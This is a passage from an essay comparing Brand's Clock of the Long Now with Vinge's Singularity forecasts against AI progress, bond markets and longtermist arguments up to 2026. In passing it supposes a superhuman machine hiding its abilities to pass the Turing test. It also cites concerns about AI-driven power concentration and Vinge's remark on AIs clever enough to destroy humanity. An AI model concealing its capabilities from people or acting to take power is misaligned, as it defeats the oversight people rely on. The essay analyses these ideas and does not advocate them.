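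Brand's chapter doesn't distinguish the three ideas. Its black hole and unknowable future belong to the event horizon, McKendree's slide to accelerating change, and Vinge's superhuman minds to the intelligence explosion. Brand says that people who expect acceleration treat the future as unknowable, but Kurzweil expected more acceleration than almost anyone and still published dates for his predictions. Treating the future as unknowable, which worried Brand, comes from the strong event-horizon claim, and people can believe in accelerating technology without accepting that claim.

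### The forecasts and the record to late 2026

Greater-than-human intelligence did not arrive before Vinge's window opened in 2005, and the window closes in about four years. He also predicted, more plainly, that it would arrive within thirty years of 1993, but no machine had met his condition by 2023.

Progress since then has been very fast. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests of AI systems into a single Capabilities Index. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, higher than the earlier trend predicted. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), in testing before its release the model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, designed three working electronic devices, and took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's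 Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check.

The same systems still fall short at more ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models, including the two at the top of the index, on real tasks from Epoch's staff, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that the business scholar Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine as capable as people in all areas, and a jagged one is far better than people at some things and worse at others.

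Sterling's complaint about definitions has therefore become a practical problem. Vinge's condition is met or close to met if the standard is solving hard physics problems, but not if it is being a reliable colleague. A better test, based on Vinge's own argument, is whether progress as a whole speeds up, because he expected superhuman minds to take over research and produce their successors sooner. A single score above the trend is weak evidence of that.

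The growth of computing does not settle the question either. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that new AI computing capacity has doubled every nine months since 2024, a growth of about 2.5 times per year. If the doubling time is constant, the growth is only exponential, but two or three years of data are too few to rule out a slowly shrinking doubling time. The data are inconsistent with the future Vinge described for a world without a Singularity, in which hardware levelled off in the early 2000s.

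In 1998 Vinge also named some symptoms to watch for, including persistent technological unemployment and research groups that no longer ran short of scientists and engineers. Another was how engineers designed software. If they kept using deterministic methods, he would bet on failure. If they turned to non-deterministic, biological approaches for their most powerful systems, the Singularity was probably on its way, and in ten or fifteen years people might describe those systems best in the language of animals. He was right about the method and roughly right about the date. From about 2012 researchers made rapid progress by training large neural networks, loosely modelled on the brain, and they now develop a system's abilities from data instead of writing them as rules. This counts against his second-ranked scenario, in which programmers never get past the limits of software engineering,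 but it does not show that his first, the very hard takeoff, is coming.

Some economists, including Quiggin (2026), remain unconvinced. In *The Singularity has been postponed*, he joked in October that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is twenty years away, and republished a 2005 review of Kurzweil that he thought still answered the current claims. The comparison fits enthusiasts' record of missed dates better than it fits the technology, since people already use AI systems for work that until recently needed an expert.

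Brand also made a forecast in his June 2000 essay for *Time*. He wrote that cars, telephones and television had each changed quickly for a while and then stabilised, because buyers came to value them for staying the same. Computers, biotechnology and nanotechnology were different, he argued, because each helped to make its own next generation. He thought fatigue in ageing societies or religious or political opposition might slow them down, though he admitted that if one country gave up a technology, another would gladly adopt it. He expected the technologies to advance at different rates, with an overall trend "much slower than the optimists expect" and "much faster than the pessimists think humanity can bear".

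The first half of Brand's forecast has held up against the boldest optimists of the time. In 1998, Yudkowsky's target date for the Singularity was 2005. Brand was also right that the technologies would separate, since AI has advanced quickly while nobody has built the self-copying assembler that nanotechnology's supporters expected. The second half is hard to check, because Brand named no pessimists and gave no measure of what humanity can bear. His forecast has no dates or quantities, so it would fit almost any future between a complete stall and an early Singularity, and it was much less likely to be proved wrong than Vinge's.

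By the end of 2030, people will know whether Vinge's date was right, provided they can agree on what counts as superhuman. They cannot find out before then whether the world after a Singularity is unknowable. They could test that only by making forecasts before a Singularity and checking them afterwards.

### The wager on the Turing test

Long Now runs Long Bets, a site where people bet money on forecasts. In its first bet, made in 2002, the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor predicted that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and Kurzweil bet that one would. The bet falls due shortly before Vinge's window closes. The $20,000 stakes will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

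Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950. Judges exchange typed messages with people and a machine and try to tell which is which. Turing left most of the details open, so the two men settled them in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002). Three judges each interview one computer and three people for two hours apiece, which makes 24 hours of conversation. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the people.

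Kapor argued that a machine without a body, senses or feelings could not talk convincingly about human experience, most of which nobody has ever written down. Kurzweil replied that machines would acquire human-level intelligence as scientists worked out how the brain operates. He also argued that no set of tricks could pass a properly designed test without such intelligence. Once a machine reached that level, he said, it would "necessarily soar past it", because circuits are faster than neurons and machines can share knowledge instantly.

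Machines have since passed shorter tests. In Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), participants chatted for five minutes with a person and an AI system at the same time. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, participants took it for the human 73% of the time. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), researchers expected the Finnish language and setting to make imitation harder, but over 36 games the judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times.

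None of this decides the bet, whose interviews last 24 times as long as Jones and Bergen's. Kurzweil himself has been strict about what counts as a pass. When people claimed in 2014 that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, he posted a transcript of his own conversation with it and found it lacking, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). The bet was still open in October 2025, when forecasters answering Barnett's (2020) question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, put the chance of a pass under its rules at 85%.

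If Kurzweil won his bet with Kapor, the result would weaken Kapor's case more than it would support Vinge's. A machine passes the Turing test by seeming human, so one that knew far more or thought far faster than any person would have to hide that to pass.

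## Whether long-term planning makes sense if the Singularity is near

In January 2001 someone on the Extropians list asked how *The Clock of the Long Now* dealt with an approaching Singularity and its likely effect on the project. The Swedish researcher Anders Sandberg replied that the Singularity was "exactly the kind of planning horizon" the book opposes. The science-fiction writer Damien Broderick then found a copy. Broderick (2001), in *Re: Stewart Brand's The Clock of the Long Now*, complained that Hillis had announced the end of everything we know and then, "with no further argument", gone on to plan a clock. He thought Brand was no better, because Brand saw a tsunami coming and proposed, in effect, to sit it out. "Somehow, I don't think he gets it," Broderick wrote. He did admire McKendree's slide, which he considered the best picture of the Singularity he had seen, and he had drawn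 something very similar himself.

Brand's best reply in the chapter is that the Clock is meant to correct short-sightedness, which he thought harmful whether or not a Singularity came, rather than to protect anyone from a Singularity. This is a good answer for people unsure about the forecast. Suppose someone wants to plant oaks for a roof that will need new beams in three centuries, and sees a 70% chance that a Singularity will make the roof irrelevant. The oaks keep 30% of their value, which may still be more than they cost. But someone who puts the chance at 99% should count only 1% of their value, and Brand gives that person no further reason to plant. He also doesn't say which correctives would still work after a Singularity, or how anyone could finish them in time.

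### Vinge's plans for a world without a Singularity

On this point Vinge was closer to Broderick. In a February 2007 talk for Long Now's series of seminars on long-term thinking, he said that people can no more imagine events after a Singularity than a flatworm can imagine opera, which almost by definition makes long-term thinking impractical if one is coming. He therefore talked about futures in which the Singularity never happens, where planning more than fifty years ahead could matter a great deal.

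The conclusion that long-term planning makes no sense follows only because Vinge defined the Singularity as a point beyond which the future is unknowable. In 1998 he admitted to Hanson that he had no decisive argument for this unknowability. If people can foresee even a few features of the world after a Singularity, or influence which kind of Singularity they get, they have something to plan for.

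His talk looks back from 2040, when "nerds in old-folks homes" wander about asking where the Singularity went. The explanation is that nobody ever learned to write software good enough for the hardware. Ever larger projects fail, some so badly that no amount of money can disguise it. Customers stop wanting faster chips that they cannot use, and manufacturers slow down, so Moore's law fails although no physical barrier stands in the way. Research on materials then stagnates too, partly for lack of better computers. People are left with superb entertainment and enormous databases that no program can properly exploit. Vinge called this period the Age of Failed Dreams, and he imagined three sequels:

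- **A Return to MADness.** Environmental stress pushes nations back to mutually assured destruction, the nuclear standoff known as MAD. One "bad afternoon" they fight the war, and the survivors dwindle to extinction.
- **The Golden Age.** Population settles peacefully at about three billion, and education and communication make ordinary people wiser than their elites. Vinge wanted research on longer lives for this reason, since anyone who might still be alive in 500 years would take the long view naturally.
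- **The Wheel of Time.** Catastrophes and recoveries follow one another, and archaeologists and "software dumpster divers" become heroes by recovering lost tools. According to Long Now's summary, Vinge thought this the most probable of the three.

Vinge argued that nobody knows how quickly a civilization recovers from disaster, because humanity has only one history to study. He recommended self-sufficient settlements away from Earth, which would spread the risk and eventually provide many histories to compare. The first step was to cut launch costs at least tenfold from the then-current $5,000 to $10,000 per kilogram. He added that settlements would probably be important after a Singularity as well. If so, at least one long-term plan makes sense whether or not a Singularity is coming.

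By late 2026 the decline he described has not begun. It depends on falling demand for hardware, and demand is rising. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had sold nearly $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, against $108 billion in all of 2025, according to 金融界's *AI基建债券“吸金黑洞”推升实际收益率* (2026), a Chinese financial news article on borrowing for AI infrastructure. Software has also made hardware more useful. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that the computation needed to train a model to a given standard falls about threefold every year. In late 2022, processing a million tokens (the fragments of text that language models work with) on GPT-3.5 cost $20. Less than three years later, a better model did the same for about four cents.

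Vinge's prediction about nanotechnology fits the evidence, since nobody has built a general assembler. His other predictions could still come true if AI companies earn too little to repay their lenders and the lenders stop paying for new chips. But his case for long-term planning rested on the chance that the Singularity would fail, and the evidence so far makes that kind of failure less likely.

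### Planning because the Singularity is near

The philosopher William MacAskill is known for defending longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is among the most important moral priorities. He and Fin Moorhouse reach the opposite conclusion from Vinge. They expect an intelligence explosion to force many decisions that will be hard to undo, so they think that considering the far future could do the most good in the years just before it.

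Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing power available to run AI models grows about 2.5 times a year, and that each unit of it does about ten times as much work as the year before, so the "population" of AI researchers could grow 25-fold annually. This growth adds little to total research effort while AI does only a small share of the work. Once AI contributes as much as people do, one unit of human effort and one of AI effort become roughly 1 + 25 = 26 units a year later, a thirteenfold rise. They conclude that a century of technological progress could arrive in under ten years, though fields that need slow or costly experiments, such as drug development, would lag behind. The conclusion requires the trends to hold until AI matches human researchers, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect power supplies and chip production to limit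 growth eventually.

To show how such speed would affect decisions, they compress the events of 1925 to 2025 into ten years. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and three months later the bomb falls on Hiroshima. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy wrote that if the government had been forced to decide within 24 hours in the actual crisis, it would probably have chosen a far riskier course. Human thought and political timetables would not speed up along with technology, so the effect would resemble living through the last century's technological changes at their actual pace, with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

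This is Brand's worry about pace layers, with a mechanism and a date added. The problems that MacAskill and Moorhouse list include concentration of power and "value lock-in", in which one set of values becomes very hard to change. They accept that people can leave some of these problems to future AI advisers, but others will arrive before trustworthy advisers do, and some remedies work only in advance. For example, an agreement to share power is easier to reach while nobody knows who will end up most powerful. They propose spreading data centres across democratic countries, holding AI companies' leaders accountable, and starting early on laws for digital minds and property in space.

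The longtermist case requires that choices made before a Singularity still have effects afterwards, in a direction people can foresee, but it doesn't require anyone to predict what a superhuman mind will think. If a Singularity sweeps away every earlier institution, it won't matter where the data centres were built. If nothing gets locked in, later generations can correct the mistakes, and the transition matters no more than any other decade. The case is strongest between these extremes, where early choices persist and are hard to undo. Vinge granted something like this in 1993, when he wrote of setting initial conditions, but he left it out in 2007.

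"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" only partly supports Brand's case. MacAskill and Moorhouse care about the far future at least as much as he does, but nearly all their proposals are for the next decade, and none involves a ten-thousand-year clock. Believing that the next few years decide everything could also produce the haste that Brand complained about. They want institutions to prepare quickly, which could mean less improvisation later, but a company racing to build the technology first can use the same deadline to justify its speed.

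Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described a much calmer transition. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," and added that so far it was "much less weird than it seems like it should be". In *Past the event horizon?*, Kahn (2025) took the horizon to mean the point where AI begins to improve itself, and reported a heated dispute over whether anyone had reached it. In *Sam Altman says the Singularity is Here, and it's Disappointingly Boring*, McKay stressed that most people's daily lives had barely changed.

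Altman's image fits the physics better than Brand's, because a traveller crossing a real event horizon notices nothing. But the traveller also cannot turn back, so an uneventful crossing doesn't mean the traveller is safe. Similarly, if all seems calm, planners may have time to adjust as problems appear, or the time for hard-to-reverse choices may be passing unnoticed. MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument applies more strongly in the second case.

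### Whether expectation alone changes behaviour

Altman also provides anecdotal support for Brand. According to Fortune (2026), he said in July 2026 that for the first time in more than a decade he had thought about "what is the next thing" after superintelligence. If he meant this literally, he expected superintelligence but went ten years without thinking about what would follow it, though he may only have meant his next project.

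Economists have looked for something more systematic in the price of long-term loans. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, use a standard result called the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + θg

Here *r* is the real interest rate, the rate after inflation. The term ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, including their chance of dying before it comes, *g* is the growth they expect, and θ measures how strongly they want to keep consumption steady over time. If ρ is 1% and θ is 1, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%. Growth of 30%, the paper's threshold for transformative AI that remains aligned with human values, gives 31%.

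People who expect to be vastly richer soon have little reason to save, and people who expect extinction have none. Either belief makes lenders scarce and raises interest rates. But in 2022, investors as a group were not behaving as if the world was about to change. In the blog post that preceded the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that America's 30-year real interest rate ended that year at only 1.6%, and had been below zero in March. They inferred that transformative AI was probably decades away, or else that markets were badly wrong.

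The test is much less sensitive to people who think a Singularity merely possible. Take a bond that pays one inflation-adjusted dollar in thirty years, and suppose growth from now on will be either 2% or 30%, with equal chances. In the second case people will be so rich that one more dollar hardly matters to them, so nearly all the bond's value comes from the first. Its price is

½ × e^(−0.03 × 30) + ½ × e^(−0.31 × 30) ≈ 0.203

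which corresponds to a yearly rate of 5.3%, far below the midpoint of 17%. A one-in-ten chance of explosive growth would raise the rate only from 3% to about 3.35%. Low rates therefore count strongly against a confident expectation of explosive growth, but a sizeable minority chance could easily disappear among the other influences on bond prices. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, adds the objection that "economic growth" is not really one thing, although the formula treats it as a single number.

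Rates have since risen. By August 2026 the 30-year real rate was above 3%, according to 金融界, which under the formula implies ordinary growth of about 2%. The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026) reported that in early October the 10-year rate, not adjusted for inflation, reached 5.34%, its highest since 2002. Strategists at the bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term rates to AI, mostly because of expected growth, and the larger part to inflation and government deficits. Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, found that the rise in 10-year rates since February was mostly in real rates, which fits poorly with ING's emphasis on inflation.

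Analysts disagree about how much of the rise in bond yields reflects expectations about AI. Yasmin (2026), in *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*, reported that a strategist at JPMorgan Private Bank thought investors might be anticipating an AI productivity boom. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, linked the rise to the quantity of bonds that AI companies and governments were selling. A company that borrows to build a data centre competes with other borrowers for money, so rates can rise even if lenders have no view about superhuman minds. The borrowers do have such views, and their huge investments are hard to reconcile with the idea that people who believe in the Singularity stop planning, though Brand might call this haste rather than long-term planning.

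The days around a new model's release offer a cleaner test, because the model has had almost no time to affect the economy. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied 30 major releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term interest rates fell around these releases and stayed lower for weeks, especially when a crowdsourced forecast of AI progress became more optimistic after the release. In an earlier paper covering 2023 and 2024, *What Does the Market Really Think About AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) found that rates typically fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

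So expectations do seem to move when AI advances, but in the opposite direction from the simple prediction. The 2025 version of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* suggested that investors might be lowering their growth forecasts. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, worked on the puzzle with the post's author and doubted that this was the whole story. Another possibility is that the releases make the future seem less certain. People often save more when they are unsure what is coming, and extra saving lowers rates. This could apply to the people Brand described, who treat the future as unknowable rather than expecting wealth or death, since someone with no idea what 2050 will bring may build up a reserve.

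People may also save more because they expect to compete for control of AI labour. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which each household's share of AI labour depends on its wealth when transformative AI is invented. Households therefore accumulate wealth beforehand, and interest rates rise to between 10% and 16% in the main scenarios. High rates could thus accompany either more saving or less, so we cannot tell from rates alone whether people have stopped preparing for the future.

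Evidence about individuals is more direct, although it concerns death rather than technology. Chow and colleagues cite studies in which Americans who thought nuclear war more likely during the Cold War saved less, but warn that this research has severe limitations. When a new AIDS treatment reached parts of Malawi, people there saved more and spent more on education, but the treatment changed their health as well as their expectations. In a second Malawian experiment, researchers changed only beliefs. They told people who were too pessimistic how long they could expect to live, and those people invested more in crops and livestock. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Expectations alone can clearly shorten plans, as Brand said. However, these people had specific information about their own lives, and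 a forecast about civilization may have much less influence on someone choosing a degree or a pension.

### Brand on AI since 2023

Brand has since come to expect much of what Vinge expected, but with little alarm. In *John Markoff, Whole Earth*, a discussion hosted by Sherman (2023), his biographer John Markoff called him a technology optimist and hardly a transhumanist. In an essay for the Long Now Foundation (2024), adapted from a November 2023 talk, Brand listed artificial intelligence among supposed "existential threats", along with Y2K, over-population and under-population. He wrote that most of them were serious, but that declaring any of them certain to end civilization was an exaggeration that distracts people from keeping it going. Civilization as a practice has continued without a gap since the first cities, even though individual civilizations die.

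That record covers threats that people could outthink, and Brand no longer assumes people can outthink AI. In a podcast interview from April 2026, *Stewart Brand, Silicon Valley's Favorite Prophet, on Life's Most Important Principle* (Klein, 2026), he called AI systems "kind of alien intelligences" and said, "It's going to move beyond human thought pretty quickly." He compared people to redwoods trying to communicate with a hummingbird that may live in their branches, and said AI was adding new pace layers to the world. He said society would need specialists who understood these systems deeply and could tell everyone else what was going on.

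The comparison between a redwood and a hummingbird is less comforting than Brand's original model. In the 2024 essay, he repeated that fast layers get all the attention and slow ones have all the power. A redwood outlives a hummingbird, but it cannot notice what the bird is doing or restrain it. Brand's specialists would have to monitor the fast layers, but in this comparison they are as slow as the redwood.

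Brand advises steering by small steps. In *Tech legend Stewart Brand on Musk, Bezos and his extraordinary life* (Rose, 2026), he recommended the method he had used at Global Business Network, which was to imagine several futures, watch for signs of each, and lean towards the ones you prefer. Rose also reported that the Clock was almost finished. In *Stewart Brand on Fixing Stuff, Modern Environmentalism, and the Nuclear Future* (Gillespie, 2026), Brand said that the way to criticise a new technology is to embrace it, experiment with it and try to break it. He had no list of dangers and trusted people he knew to look for them. He did not expect them to prevent everything, and thought some things would probably go "pretty calamitous, and then we negotiate". He had in mind weapons such as poison gas, which armies used before governments made it taboo.

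Negotiation is possible only if there is time for it and the calamity leaves someone to negotiate with. At the 2007 seminar, Vinge said he doubted that AIs would exterminate humanity, because they would be wise enough to keep people as a backup. When Brand asked how long AIs would be clever enough to destroy humanity but not yet wise enough to spare it, Vinge answered, "About four hours."
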